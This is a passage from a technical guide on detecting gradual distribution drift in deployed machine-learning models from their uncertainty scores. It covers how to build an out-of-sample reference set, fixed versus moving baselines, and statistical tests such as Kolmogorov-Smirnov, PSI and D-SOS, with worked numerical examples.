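Even if both sets of scores are out-of-sample, they can differ for reasons other than drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the common theoretical assumption that data from before deployment are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Live data arrive in sequence from a distribution that may change. In practice, engineers also select and alter training data in ways that affect the scores.

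Engineers may discard unreadable scans and incomplete forms before training, but a deployed model often has to process them, so its uncertainty is higher on live data from the first day. The gap caused by this curation stays roughly constant, while a gap caused by gradual drift starts near zero and grows, which helps to tell them apart.

Engineers also resample training data to balance the classes. Suppose a fraud detector has a mean uncertainty of 0.60 on fraudulent payments and 0.20 on honest ones. If half the payments in the balanced training data are fraudulent, the overall training mean is 0.40. If only 1% of live payments are fraudulent, the live mean is about 0.20, even though the mean for each class is the same. Weighting the classes in the training mean by their live shares would remove the difference, but an operator without labels has to estimate those shares.

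Many image models train on augmented data, which includes shifted, cropped or otherwise altered copies of images. These copies are often harder to classify, so scoring them would raise the baseline uncertainty. But augmentation doesn't remove the advantage a model has on images it was trained on. Chen and Pattabiraman found that a network classified 64% of altered training images correctly, but only 46% of altered test images.

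The mix of conditions can also differ between training and live data. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats training data as a mixture of ordinary and crisis periods, in proportions that may not match the next period after deployment. Suppose a hospital model's mean uncertainty is 0.35 in ordinary weeks and 0.60 during flu epidemics, and a fifth of its training data come from epidemics. Its mean uncertainty on the training data is 0.40, but the mean for a live week will usually be close to 0.35 or 0.60. The paper also found that engineers can't reliably estimate the effect of such a mismatch before deployment, because they would have to forecast the future mix.

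Consecutive live inputs are often statistically dependent, as when many scans come from one patient or many messages from one advertising campaign. In Cotti and colleagues' data, each three-second sample began a third of a second after the previous one, so neighbouring samples shared eight ninths of their content. Engineers often shuffle training data, which hides this dependence.

Batch averages vary more when scores within a batch are positively correlated. The example classifier's weekly mean has a standard deviation of 0.01 only if the inputs are independent. Suppose instead that ten patients each supplied ten of the 100 inputs, and that scores from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the weekly mean would be 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, times as large, and its standard deviation would rise to about 0.023. A drift of 0.03 would then be only 1.3 standard deviations instead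 of three.

Faults in the live data pipeline can also change uncertainty scores. A sensor may start to report temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or a software update may replace missing values with zero. Uncertainty can rise because the inputs differ from the training data, or fall because many different inputs now contain the same default value. The remedy is to repair the pipeline, since retraining on corrupted data could make the problem permanent.

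A model's decisions can change the data it later receives. If a lender rejects every applicant its model is uncertain about, and brokers stop sending similar applicants, live uncertainty falls only because those people no longer appear in the data. The lender also never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. A spam filter can instead raise live uncertainty if spammers keep rewriting their messages until some get through.

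Without live labels, the operator often can't tell which of these causes made uncertainty rise, or whether errors have also risen.

### What training scores are good for

In-sample scores make a poor baseline, but they can help engineers find problems in the training data. A high in-sample score means the model remained uncertain about an example even though training pushed it towards the label. The example may be hard, like a photograph too blurred to tell a dog from a wolf, or rare, like the only photograph of a particular breed. The label may also be wrong.

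Mislabelled examples can escape this check, because an overfitted model may learn a wrong label confidently. Engineers can find more of them by scoring each example with a model that was not trained on it. For example, if that model gives "wolf" a 97% probability for a picture labelled "dog", someone should check the label against the picture.

Wrong labels may also be concentrated in one period. In *dashi*, a paper on a software library for studying changes in datasets, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) simulated 96,000 records of tests for diabetes in pregnancy over four years. Coding errors in the first two years gave many patients with low blood glucose a diabetes label. Models trained on the early records did badly on later, correctly coded ones. A model trained on all four years would probably be too uncertain about some patients, because similar records would have conflicting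 labels. Its live scores could then look stable even though the baseline was wrong. Sorting training scores by date might reveal this problem before deployment.

Engineers can also use these scores to find groups of similar inputs on which the model is weak, such as scans from one hospital or messages in one language. In Mexican COVID-19 records, Fernández-Narro and colleagues found that some types of health institution contributed very few patients and that two types differed sharply from the rest. Engineers can calculate the mean out-of-sample score for each group and keep it as a separate baseline. If the deployed model is uncertain about one hospital's patients, the operator can then see whether that uncertainty is new.

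Dated training data can also show how fast the data drifted in the past. Engineers fit a model to the early months, then score it on the later months in order. A random split would hide the trend, because the model would learn from every month and its held-out scores would vary less over time. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that mixing old and recent data in random splits can make a model look more robust than it is.

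Suppose the example classifier's engineers have 104 weeks of training data. They fit a model to the first 52 weeks and score the rest. If the mean uncertainty rises from 0.40 to 0.45 over those later weeks, drift has been adding about 0.001 a week. If each weekly mean normally varies by 0.01, the standard error of the slope is about 0.0001, so the trend is clear even though neighbouring weeks don't differ noticeably. The engineers should leave out the first 52 weeks when estimating the slope, because in-sample scores would add an artificial jump where the later weeks begin.

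The result is only an estimate, because the final model will have learned from more data and future drift may be faster or slower. It can still help an operator judge how long a model is likely to remain usable and how small a change the monitor must detect.

Past data may also contain several kinds of change at once. Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined 2.6 million emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain, with models that used the dispatcher's notes to predict whether a life was in danger. The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service adopted new protocols and a new storage system. Models trained only on the earliest data performed worst in later years. The notes also varied with the seasons and drifted continuously.

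The models performed best on calls from 2020, whichever years they were trained on. The researchers attribute this to lockdown reducing the variety of injuries and routine emergencies, which made the remaining calls easier to classify. They measured performance with labels, but the models' uncertainty probably fell that year too. If so, an operator who used 2020 as the reference period might have mistaken the return of ordinary emergencies for drift.

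### Reading the two scores together

An average over all inputs can hide changes within a region, so it helps to compare training-period and live uncertainty region by region. In the table below, the training-period scores are out-of-sample.

| Training period | Live data | Likely explanation | Slowly evolving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Familiar inputs | Probably small, unless the right answers have changed |
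| Low | High | New kinds of input, or a data fault | Possibly growing, especially if scores keep rising |
| High | High | A known weakness | Grows if the region receives more of the inputs |
| High | Low | Easier inputs, a data fault or misplaced confidence | Can hide a rise elsewhere |

Low uncertainty on both training and live data is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the model is still accurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of networks designed for data with links between items. Under covariate shift, the networks in an ensemble continued to agree even as their errors grew. Training had made them so similar that, in classification tasks, their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum. It is therefore worth occasionally labelling samples from regions where the model is confident, particularly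 if mistakes would have serious consequences.

A change from low uncertainty on training data to high uncertainty on live data is the method's clearest warning. The operator should check when it began. A sudden jump suggests a new data source or a fault, while a steady rise suggests gradual drift. If uncertainty was high from the first live batch, the training data may not have represented that region of inputs properly, or someone may have used in-sample scores by mistake.

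Where uncertainty is high in both periods, the scores within the region may stay constant while the overall danger grows because more inputs fall there. Suppose the example classifier has a familiar region, which receives 80% of inputs and has a mean uncertainty of 0.38, and a weak region, which receives 20% and has a mean of 0.48. The overall mean is 0.40. If the weak region's share rises by one percentage point a week, the overall mean rises by 0.001 a week, as in the running example. After 30 weeks, the share is 50% and the overall mean is 0.43.

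If a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and 25% of unfamiliar ones, its overall error rate rises from 9% to 15% when the share of unfamiliar inputs grows from 20% to 50%. An operator who tracked only the mean uncertainty score within each group would see no change. Tracking each group's share of the inputs as well would reveal the cause.

Uncertainty may fall because easier cases have replaced hard ones, or because the model has become confidently wrong. Cotti and colleagues therefore treated both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty as suspicious, and compared each live sample with training samples for which the model predicted the same activity. Pooling all activities can hide a change that is clear within one of them. Their best version detected 82.5% of samples from changed conditions, such as a different person or room. The detection rate varied considerably with the receiver's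 position, so the same kind of change did not always affect uncertainty in the same way.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in an overall average. If two regions each receive half of the inputs, and the score rises by 0.03 in one and falls by 0.03 in the other, the mean stays at 0.40 even though the first region may be getting steadily more dangerous.

### What happens with the wrong baseline

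Suppose the example classifier's team uses in-sample scores as its baseline. The in-sample mean is 0.25, while the out-of-sample mean for the same period is 0.40. The difference of 0.15 is 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single score, about the same ratio as for the overfitted CIFAR-10 network.

In the first week of live use, nothing has changed and the weekly mean is 0.40. But the standard error of that mean is 0.01, so the mean is 15 standard errors above the baseline and the monitor signals severe drift. It does the same every week. The team investigates, finds nothing wrong with the data and concludes that the monitor is too sensitive.

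The team then tolerates any weekly mean up to 0.55, which is 0.15 above the usual live value. This stops the false alarms. When the real drift begins, it raises the mean by 0.001 a week, so the mean takes 150 weeks, or almost three years, to reach the new limit. With the correct baseline of 0.40 and a limit three standard errors above it, the mean would have reached the limit after 30 weeks.

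## Building the reference set

Engineers can get out-of-sample scores for the reference set from held-out data, cross-validation or bagged models, each of which has a different drawback.

### Held-out, out-of-fold and out-of-bag scores

The simplest method is to set some data aside before training and score it with the finished model. This requires only one fit, and the same model scores both the reference set and the live inputs, but it learns from less data. The held-out set should also not have been used during development. If engineers used it to decide when to stop training, for example, the model is slightly adapted to it.

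Uncertainty scores don't need labels, so when labels are scarce, a team can train on every labelled example and build the reference set from unlabelled inputs collected in the same period.

Cross-validation lets the team use all its data for both training and the reference set. Engineers divide the training data into equal parts, called folds. For each fold, they fit a model on the other folds and use it to score the fold left out, so every training example gets an out-of-fold score. Ten folds need ten extra fits. Each of these models is trained on only 90% of the data, so it may be slightly less confident than the final model. If that raised the example classifier's baseline from 0.40 to 0.41, its uncertainty would take 40 weeks instead of 30 to drift up to a limit three standard errors above the baseline.

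Out-of-bag scores don't require training extra models, but they are available only for models that use bagging, such as random forests. Bagging trains each member of an ensemble on a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Each sample therefore leaves out about 37% of the examples, and engineers score each example using only the members that weren't trained on it.

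This creates a small mismatch. In a forest of 100 trees, about 37 score each reference example, while all 100 score each live input. If each tree votes for one of two classes, the entropy of M votes is too low by about 1/(2M) nats on average, which is 0.014 for 37 votes and 0.005 for 100. Live scores would therefore look about 0.009 nats higher without any drift, which is almost as much as the example classifier's weekly mean normally varies. Scoring each live input with a random 37 trees removes the mismatch, and using a forest of 1,000 trees shrinks it to less than 0.001 nats.

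Kamulete's rule against mixing in-sample and out-of-sample scores is part of D-SOS, a test of whether new data are worse than the reference, not just different from it. Users can satisfy the rule by giving the package scores from a fresh validation set or by having it compute out-of-bag scores after a single fit. A slower version refits the scoring model each time the test shuffles the reference and new examples, by default up to 2,000 times.

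### Transcend and Transcendent

Malware detectors age quickly because attackers keep changing their programs, and researchers in this field have developed a detailed procedure for scoring training data. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, introduced it, and Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, produced a cheaper version called Transcendent. The original procedure compares each training example with the rest of the training data:

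1. Remove one example, fit the classifier to the others and predict the class of the removed example.
2. Compute how poorly the example fits its predicted class. For a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, an example near the boundary fits poorly.
3. Find the share of examples in that class that fit equally poorly or worse. This share is the example's p-value. If only 8 of 100 examples fit as poorly, the p-value is 0.08.
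4. Repeat this for every training example, then choose a threshold for each class that separates the p-values of correct predictions from those of wrong ones.

A live input gets a p-value in the same way, and the system rejects the prediction if the p-value is below the threshold for the predicted class. Separate thresholds are useful because one class of app, harmless or malicious, may normally be more varied than the other. Transcendent searches for the thresholds that give the best F1 score on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of all predictions. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found, and its maximum is 1.) This search needs labels, although scoring an input does not.

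Removing examples one at a time is rarely practical. In Barbero and colleagues' main experiment with Android apps, one fit took ten minutes, and they estimated that this procedure would need 1.9 years of processor time. Using ten folds instead took 46 hours, and using a single held-out set took 11.5 hours. A third version, which took about 36 hours, kept all ten fold models. Each model compares a live input with the fold it was not trained on, and a majority vote decides whether to accept the prediction. The same models score both the reference and the live data, which avoids the mismatch in ordinary cross-validation.

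The researchers trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. Average F1 on accepted predictions was 0.83 with ordinary folds, 0.76 with the held-out set and 0.95 with the ten-model vote. Without rejection, F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48. They attribute the held-out set's lower score to its small share of the data, which makes the result depend on how the data happens to be split.

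Transcendent accepts or rejects inputs one at a time, but its rejection rate can also reveal gradual drift. At calibration, its thresholds corresponded to about 20 rejections a day. The actual rate started close to that, rose slowly over the years and averaged 26 a day. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating such a rise as a sign that the model is getting worse.

The gains were smaller on newer data. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested four versions of Transcendent on Android apps from 2022 to 2024. They used unlabelled scores to set thresholds that matched the number of apps analysts could review. Rejection raised F1 by 6 to 7 percentage points, to only 38% to 45%.

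### How many examples are enough

The reference mean is an estimate. Individual scores from the example classifier have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the mean of 400 reference examples has a standard error of 0.10/√400, or 0.005. That is half the normal variation of the weekly mean. With 2,500 examples, the standard error falls to 0.002.

Random variation in the weekly means averages out over time, but error in the baseline does not, because the operator compares every later week with the same number. Suppose the true mean is 0.40 and the 400 reference examples happen to average 0.395. The mean of a year's live scores has a standard error of 0.0014, so even without drift it will probably lie more than three standard errors above the baseline. An operator who pooled the year's data would then wrongly detect drift.

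Error in the reference mean also affects an alarm based on a single week's data. In the table, the alarm limit is 0.03 above the reference mean, which is three standard errors of the weekly mean. The typical error in the reference mean is 0.005 with 400 reference examples and 0.002 with 2,500.

| Reference mean | Limit | False alarms without drift | Weeks until the running drift reaches the limit |
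|---|---|---|---|
| 0.395 | 0.425 | One in 160 weeks | 25 |
| 0.398 | 0.428 | One in 390 weeks | 28 |
| 0.400 | 0.430 | One in 740 weeks | 30 |
| 0.402 | 0.432 | One in 1,460 weeks | 32 |
| 0.405 | 0.435 | One in 4,300 weeks | 35 |

So with 400 examples, ordinary sampling variation can change the false alarm rate by a factor of more than four in either direction. The operator can't tell which row applies, because the true mean is unknown.

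Factory engineers have long had to deal with baseline error in control charts, which compare measurements from a production line with a baseline sample. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) describes the effect of this error as profound. In its example of a chart that adds up deviations, the average time to a false alarm depends on which baseline sample the engineers happened to draw. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) adds that baseline error can make early false alarms more likely even when the average time to a false alarm gets longer.

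*CUSUM ARL* (2019) argues that this variation doesn't always matter, because good and bad baselines balance out in the long run if engineers collect a fresh baseline after every alarm. That argument doesn't apply to a model that keeps one reference for years.

The reference set needs enough separate batches as well as enough examples. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline batches when engineers need a firm limit on false alarms. With 25 batches, a chart designed for an average run of 30 batches achieved between about 24 and 31. For a deployed model, several weeks of reference data also let the operator measure how much weekly means vary instead of assuming that inputs are independent. The standard deviation estimated from four weekly means is typically off by about 40%, compared with about 14% from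 25 weekly means.

A reasonable rule is to make the reference 25 times as large as a live batch, so that its standard error is a fifth of the batch's. A weekly batch of 100 inputs would call for 2,500 reference examples. Related examples provide less information than independent ones. If each patient supplies ten scans whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, 400 scans provide as much information about the mean as 73 independent ones.

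### Seasons and groups

A large reference set can still mislead if it leaves out conditions that regularly occur in live data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of monitoring without labels, treats recurring drift as a separate type and gives seasons as an example. Suppose the example classifier's weekly mean is normally 0.38 in summer and 0.42 in winter. If the reference covers only summer, a typical winter week will be four standard errors above the baseline.

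A reference that covers the whole year has the right average, 0.40, but a typical winter week is two standard errors above that average. About one winter week in six would cross a limit of three standard errors by chance. In summer, the mean would have to rise by 0.05 to reach the same limit, so a drift that began in spring could go undetected until the weather changed.

Comparing each week with the same season solves this, but it splits the reference into smaller pieces. If a year's reference contains 5,200 examples, each four-week period has only 400, and its baseline is again uncertain by 0.005. Small groups have the same problem. A hospital that supplies 2% of a reference of 2,500 contributes 50 examples, so its mean is uncertain by 0.014. Engineers can collect extra examples from small groups and give those examples less weight in the overall mean.

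Engineers should also keep related examples together when they split the data. If some of a patient's scans are in the training set and others are in the reference set, the model may be unusually confident about the reference scans because it was trained on very similar images.

### Rescoring after a change

Engineers have to recompute the reference scores whenever the model or the preprocessing changes, so they should keep the raw reference inputs and run them through the new system before it goes live.

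If a retrained model learns from the old reference examples, its uncertainty scores on them become in-sample. Engineers must either keep those examples out of training permanently or choose a new reference set.

If privacy rules forbid storing raw inputs, a team can run the old and new models side by side on the same live inputs for a few weeks. The average difference between their scores gives a rough correction to the baseline mean, provided neither model has been trained on those inputs.

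### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference stays the same until someone replaces it, while a moving reference follows the live data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used both. On small artificial streams, they compared each stretch of data with the stretch just before it. For a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, they compared every stretch with one set from before the drift. Using a single set also took much less computation.

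The choice between a moving and a fixed reference matters a great deal when drift is gradual. Suppose the example classifier's operator compares each week with the week four weeks earlier. Drift adds 0.001 a week to the mean uncertainty, so the expected difference is always 0.004. Each weekly mean has a standard error of 0.01, which gives their difference a standard error of 0.014, so the expected difference is only about 0.3 standard errors. The table compares this with a fixed reference of 2,500 examples.

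| Weeks since the drift began | Rise above the fixed reference | In standard errors | Rise above four weeks earlier | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 9.8 | 0.004 | 0.3 |

With the moving reference, the evidence of drift never gets stronger. An occasional alarm would be almost indistinguishable from a false alarm.

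A growing reference, which keeps the original data and adds each new week's data, is a partial remedy. If it starts with 2,500 examples, the gap between the live mean and the reference mean takes about 44 weeks to reach 0.03, instead of 30. Seldon's library can update the reference by keeping only the most recent inputs, which gives a moving reference, or by keeping a random sample of everything seen so far, which behaves like a growing one.

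Moving references, however, adapt to the seasons and stop alarms about harmless changes. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that raises mean uncertainty by 0.03 without causing more errors. With a fixed reference and a limit of 0.03, about half of all later weeks would trigger an alarm. With a reference from four weeks earlier, the alarms would end after four weeks.

Herzog and colleagues wanted to send the 400 most uncertain apps each month to analysts. They compared three ways of setting the uncertainty threshold, using 16 combinations of classifier and score. A threshold frozen after the first six months typically missed the target by 257 apps a month, compared with 205 for one based on all earlier months and 148 for one based on the latest six months. Much of the frozen threshold's error came from a fall in the number of apps, from 5,600 a month to 1,700.

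These figures measure how steady the analysts' workload was, not how well each threshold revealed drift. For one classifier, the frozen threshold sent analysts 1,159 apps a month, almost three times the target, while the moving six-month threshold sent 570. The moving threshold kept most of the excess from reaching analysts, but a drift monitor uses that excess as its signal. An attacker could exploit this by changing inputs slowly enough that a moving reference shifts with them.

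The best compromise is to keep both a recent reference set and a fixed one. The recent set detects sudden changes, and the fixed set measures the total change since the start. If live uncertainty scores are high compared with both, something has probably changed in the last few weeks. If they are high only compared with the fixed set, the change is either gradual or old.

When a team decides that a change is harmless, it can adopt a new fixed reference, but it should keep the original and record the difference. Otherwise three approved changes of 0.03 could add up to 0.09 without anyone deciding that 0.09 was acceptable. Frequent retraining can also hide the total, because each new model has a new baseline. Running the original model in the background on a sample of live inputs would preserve the long-term comparison.

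For seasonal data, the operator can also compare each week with the same four weeks of the previous year. This removes seasonal effects and still detects the running drift, which after a year produces a difference of 0.052, or 4.6 standard errors. But the comparison measures at most one year's change. The operator still needs the fixed reference because a drift of less than about 0.0006 a week would never exceed a limit of three standard errors in this comparison.

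### A worked example from DataEval

An operator also needs to know how much two samples can differ when nothing has changed. The DataEval tutorial *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* measures this baseline difference. It uses the YOLOv8 object detector and three separate sets, labelled "train", "val" and "test", of 200 everyday photographs each from a public collection. The drifted data are 200 drone pictures taken over open water.

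The detector produces about 5,600 to 14,000 candidate detections for each set, and the software computes an entropy score for each detection. It then measures the Wasserstein distance between sets of scores, which is the average amount the scores in one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other. For example, if every score rose by 0.03, the distance would be 0.03.

The distance between "train" and "val" is the noise floor. The software divides the distance between "train" and any new set by this floor, and signals drift when the ratio exceeds a threshold the operator can adjust. The ratio was 0.20 for the "test" photographs and 3.43 for the drone pictures, so the software correctly flagged only the drone pictures.

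A floor set from one pair of samples is unreliable, though. All three sets of photographs came from the same source, yet "val" was five times as far from "train" as "test" was. If the tutorial had used "test" to set the floor, "val" would have had a ratio of about 5 and the drone pictures about 17, so a threshold of 3 would have raised a false alarm on "val". An operator can get a more reliable floor by splitting the reference set at random many times and using a high percentile of the resulting distances. Each split should keep all detections from an image together, because they are related.

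The name "train" is also misleading, because the detector was not trained on the photographs in that set. It had already been trained on COCO, a different collection, to recognize 80 classes of object. The scores on all three sets were therefore out-of-sample, which is why the comparison worked.

If someone followed the labels literally and used the model's real training data, the inflated floor would hide the drift instead of causing constant false alarms. For the example classifier, the in-sample mean is 0.25 and the out-of-sample mean is 0.40, so the floor would be about 0.15. After 30 weeks of drift, the distance between the live and training scores would be about 0.18, only 1.2 times the floor.

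### When the training data are unavailable

As the tutorial shows, an operator can build a reference set without the model's training data. Operators who use a company's language model through an interface rarely know what it was trained on. The operator can collect requests from the first weeks of use, check a sample of the answers by hand, and use the uncertainty scores from that period as the baseline.

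Because such a reference describes the launch rather than the training period, it can show that requests have changed since launch, but not whether the requests at launch were already unfamiliar to the model. The manual checks are important because a baseline from a period of poor answers would make poor answers look normal.

Public benchmarks are a risky substitute because a language model may have been trained on their questions, which would make its scores in-sample. The operator's own recent requests are safer, especially if they were made after the model's training ended.

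The provider may also change the model without much notice, so the operator should choose a fixed version where possible. It also helps to measure the model's uncertainty on the same few hundred prompts every week, with the same settings. If uncertainty rises by 0.03 on live requests and by about the same amount on these prompts, the model or its settings have probably changed. If it rises only on live requests, the requests have probably changed.

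## Testing one batch of live scores

Once an operator has a reference set, they can use a two-sample test to compare it with each new batch of live scores. The test reduces the difference to one number and signals drift if that number passes a threshold. At a 5% threshold, the test raises a false alarm on about one batch in 20 for an unchanged model. For the example classifier, the two samples are a week's 100 live scores and 2,500 reference scores.

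### Comparing whole distributions

Seldon's library uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test by default for a classifier's entropy scores. For every possible score s, the software computes F(s), the share of scores at or below s, in each sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_live(s) − F_ref(s)|

For n live and m reference scores, the 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which gives 0.139 for 100 live and 2,500 reference scores. After 30 weeks of the running drift, the mean score has risen from 0.40 to 0.43, and the gap between the two cumulative distributions is widest at a score of 0.415. About 56% of reference scores and 44% of live scores lie below that point, so the true distance is 0.12.

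A single test in week 30 would detect the drift about two times in three, even though the true distance of 0.12 is below the threshold. The measured distance is usually larger than the true one, because D is the widest gap and random variation widens some gaps. Even without drift, samples of these sizes are about 0.09 apart on average. In week 10 the true distance is only 0.04, and the test would usually miss the drift.

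Two related tests use all the gaps instead of only the widest. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up their squares, and the Anderson-Darling test does the same but gives more weight to the tails. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) compared versions of all three in simulations. With a sample size of 1,000, Kolmogorov-Smirnov detected a difference in the middle of the distribution 45% of the time, Anderson-Darling 19% and Cramér-von Mises 15%. For a difference in the tails, Anderson-Darling was best at every sample size, so it is a good choice if the operator is worried about a small group of very uncertain inputs.

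The Wasserstein distance, which DataEval's tutorial uses, is the total area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_live(s) − F_ref(s)| ds

The running drift produces a true W of 0.03 after 30 weeks. Without drift, W averages about 0.013 for these sample sizes.

W has no simple threshold formula like the one for D, but a permutation test can provide a threshold. The software pools all 2,600 scores, picks 100 at random to serve as the live batch and computes W. It repeats this thousands of times and signals drift if the real W is larger than 95% of the W values from these random batches. The test works for any statistic, provided the scores are independent. If each patient supplied several scans, the software should keep each patient's scores together when selecting the random batches.

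### Counting uncertain predictions

An operator can also label each prediction as certain or uncertain and compare the shares with a chi-squared test, as Seldon's library does for the margin. The test arranges the predictions in four cells, for certain and uncertain predictions in the live and reference data, and computes

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts assume that both samples have the same share of uncertain predictions. With four cells, the 5% threshold is 3.84.

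Suppose the example classifier's operator counts scores above 0.50 as uncertain. About 397 of the 2,500 reference scores, or 16%, are above that level. After 30 weeks of drift, a live batch of 100 is expected to have 24 uncertain predictions, compared with about 16 if both samples had the same share. That difference gives a χ² of 4.7, enough to signal drift. With 23 uncertain predictions, χ² would be 3.6 and the test would miss the drift.

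The test's sensitivity depends on the cutoff. With the single-input alarm's cutoff of 0.63, the expected number rises only from one to two, which is far too small a change for the test to detect reliably. A cutoff near the middle works best when all scores rise together, while a high cutoff suits a change that affects only a few inputs.

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the borrowers a credit model scores still resemble those in its development data. The operator sorts the reference scores into bins, often ten of equal size, and compares the share of scores in each bin:

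PSI = Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ) ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is bin j's share of the reference scores and qⱼ is its share of the live scores. For example, a bin whose share rises from 10% to 16% adds 0.06 × ln 1.6, or about 0.028, to the PSI. Under a rule of thumb from 1994, a PSI below 0.10 counts as stable and one above 0.25 is a possible reason to rebuild the model. Some operators set the alarm at 0.2.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, criticise such fixed levels because they ignore the sample size. If nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of bins minus one. That assumes the reference shares are exact. Sampling error in the reference set adds a second term, so with B bins

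Average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

For the example classifier with ten bins, this is 9 × (1/100 + 1/2,500), or 0.094. Even without drift, PSI averages nearly half of an alarm level of 0.2. The table shows how the average and the 5% thresholds change with batch size for a reference set of 2,500.

| Live scores | Average PSI without drift | 5% threshold for PSI | 5% threshold for D |
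|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.184 | 0.345 | 0.194 |
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.176 | 0.139 |
| 200 | 0.049 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.051 |

A fixed PSI alarm level is too sensitive for small batches and not sensitive enough for large ones. In Potgieter and colleagues' simulations with ten bins, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 even though nothing had changed. With a moderate shift (a true PSI of 0.10), it reached 0.25 in 54.6% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500, because larger samples gave more accurate estimates and the true value was below the alarm level. The drift in the running example has a true PSI of about 0.09 after 30 weeks. With very large batches, PSI would not reach 0.2 until about week 46.

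Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*. Each day's batch came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days at a batch size of 50. The average number of days with alarms fell to 29 at a batch size of 100, 12.2 at 150 and 1.6 at 200.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a single uncertainty score. At a batch size of 100, one PSI with ten equal bins should exceed 0.2 on only a few percent of days. Monitoring 14 features makes a false alarm more likely, but that alone would not explain alarms on 29 days out of 30. Sparse bins may also have contributed. The logarithm is undefined for an empty bin, so software often substitutes a tiny share, which can raise PSI sharply.

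Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing PSI with a chi-squared statistic and a stated tolerance, such as a change of five percentage points in any bin's share. The test signals drift only if changes within that tolerance are unlikely to explain the data. This avoids alarms about trivial changes in large samples, but it needs a lot of data. In the running example, drift raises the top bin's share from 10% to 16% after 30 weeks, which is outside the tolerance. But with only 100 live scores, the statistic would average about 18, and the threshold would be above 50. The threshold is that high because the test has to allow for every bin changing by five points at once.

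### Testing whether a batch is worse

The tests above respond to harmless differences as well as dangerous ones. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes D-SOS, a test meant to detect only batches that are worse than the reference. With uncertainty scores, "worse" means more uncertain.

D-SOS builds on the AUC, which here is the chance that a random live score is higher than a random reference score. Without drift, the AUC is 0.5. D-SOS uses a weighted version that emphasises high scores:

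T = ∫ F_ref(s)² [1 − F_live(s)] dF_ref(s)

The part in brackets is the share of live scores above s, which Kamulete calls the contamination rate. The weight F_ref(s)² is close to 0 when s is low and close to 1 when s is high.

A simpler way to compute the same number is to cube the share of reference scores below each live score, average the cubes over the batch, and divide by 3. A live score at the reference median contributes 0.5³/3, or 0.04, while one at the 99th percentile contributes 0.32.

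Without drift, T averages 1/12, or 0.083. With 100 live scores and 2,500 reference scores, its standard deviation is about 0.0096, so the 5% threshold is 0.083 + 1.645 × 0.0096, or 0.099. After 30 weeks of the running drift, T averages about 0.111. As with the other tests, the reference scores must be out-of-sample. For small samples, Kamulete's software manual recommends a permutation test instead of this approximation.

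Suppose the example classifier stops receiving both its easiest and its hardest inputs. The mean score stays at 0.40, but the standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The true Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is then 0.16, so the test will usually signal drift. T falls to about 0.058, and D-SOS raises no alarm.

If the standard deviation instead rises to 0.15, more inputs get very high scores, but the mean is still 0.40, so a test of the mean would detect nothing. The true Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only 0.10. T averages about 0.103, just above its threshold, because the extra high scores count more than the extra low ones.

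D-SOS does not detect falls in uncertainty, so an operator should test for those separately. In a very large batch, it can also signal a rise too small to matter. A Bayesian version in Kamulete's software lets the user choose a threshold higher than 1/12 for the value of T that counts as adverse.

### How the tests perform on the running drift

The next table compares the tests on a single batch in week 30. All have a false alarm rate of about 5% except PSI, whose rate is slightly lower at an alarm level of 0.2.

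| Test | Typical value in week 30 | Threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | 0.03 | 0.02 | About 85% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.12 (true distance) | 0.139 | About 65% |
| Share of scores above 0.50 | 24% | 24% | About 55% |
| PSI with ten bins | 0.18 | 0.2 | About 40% |
| D-SOS | 0.111 | 0.099 | Almost 90% |

The test of the mean does well because the drift raises every score by the same amount. D-SOS also benefits from testing only for increases, and the test of the mean would reach 90% if it did the same. For a monitor meant mainly to detect rising uncertainty, either test is a better default than PSI. Kolmogorov-Smirnov is a useful addition because it can also detect falls and some changes in shape.

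### Batch size and delay

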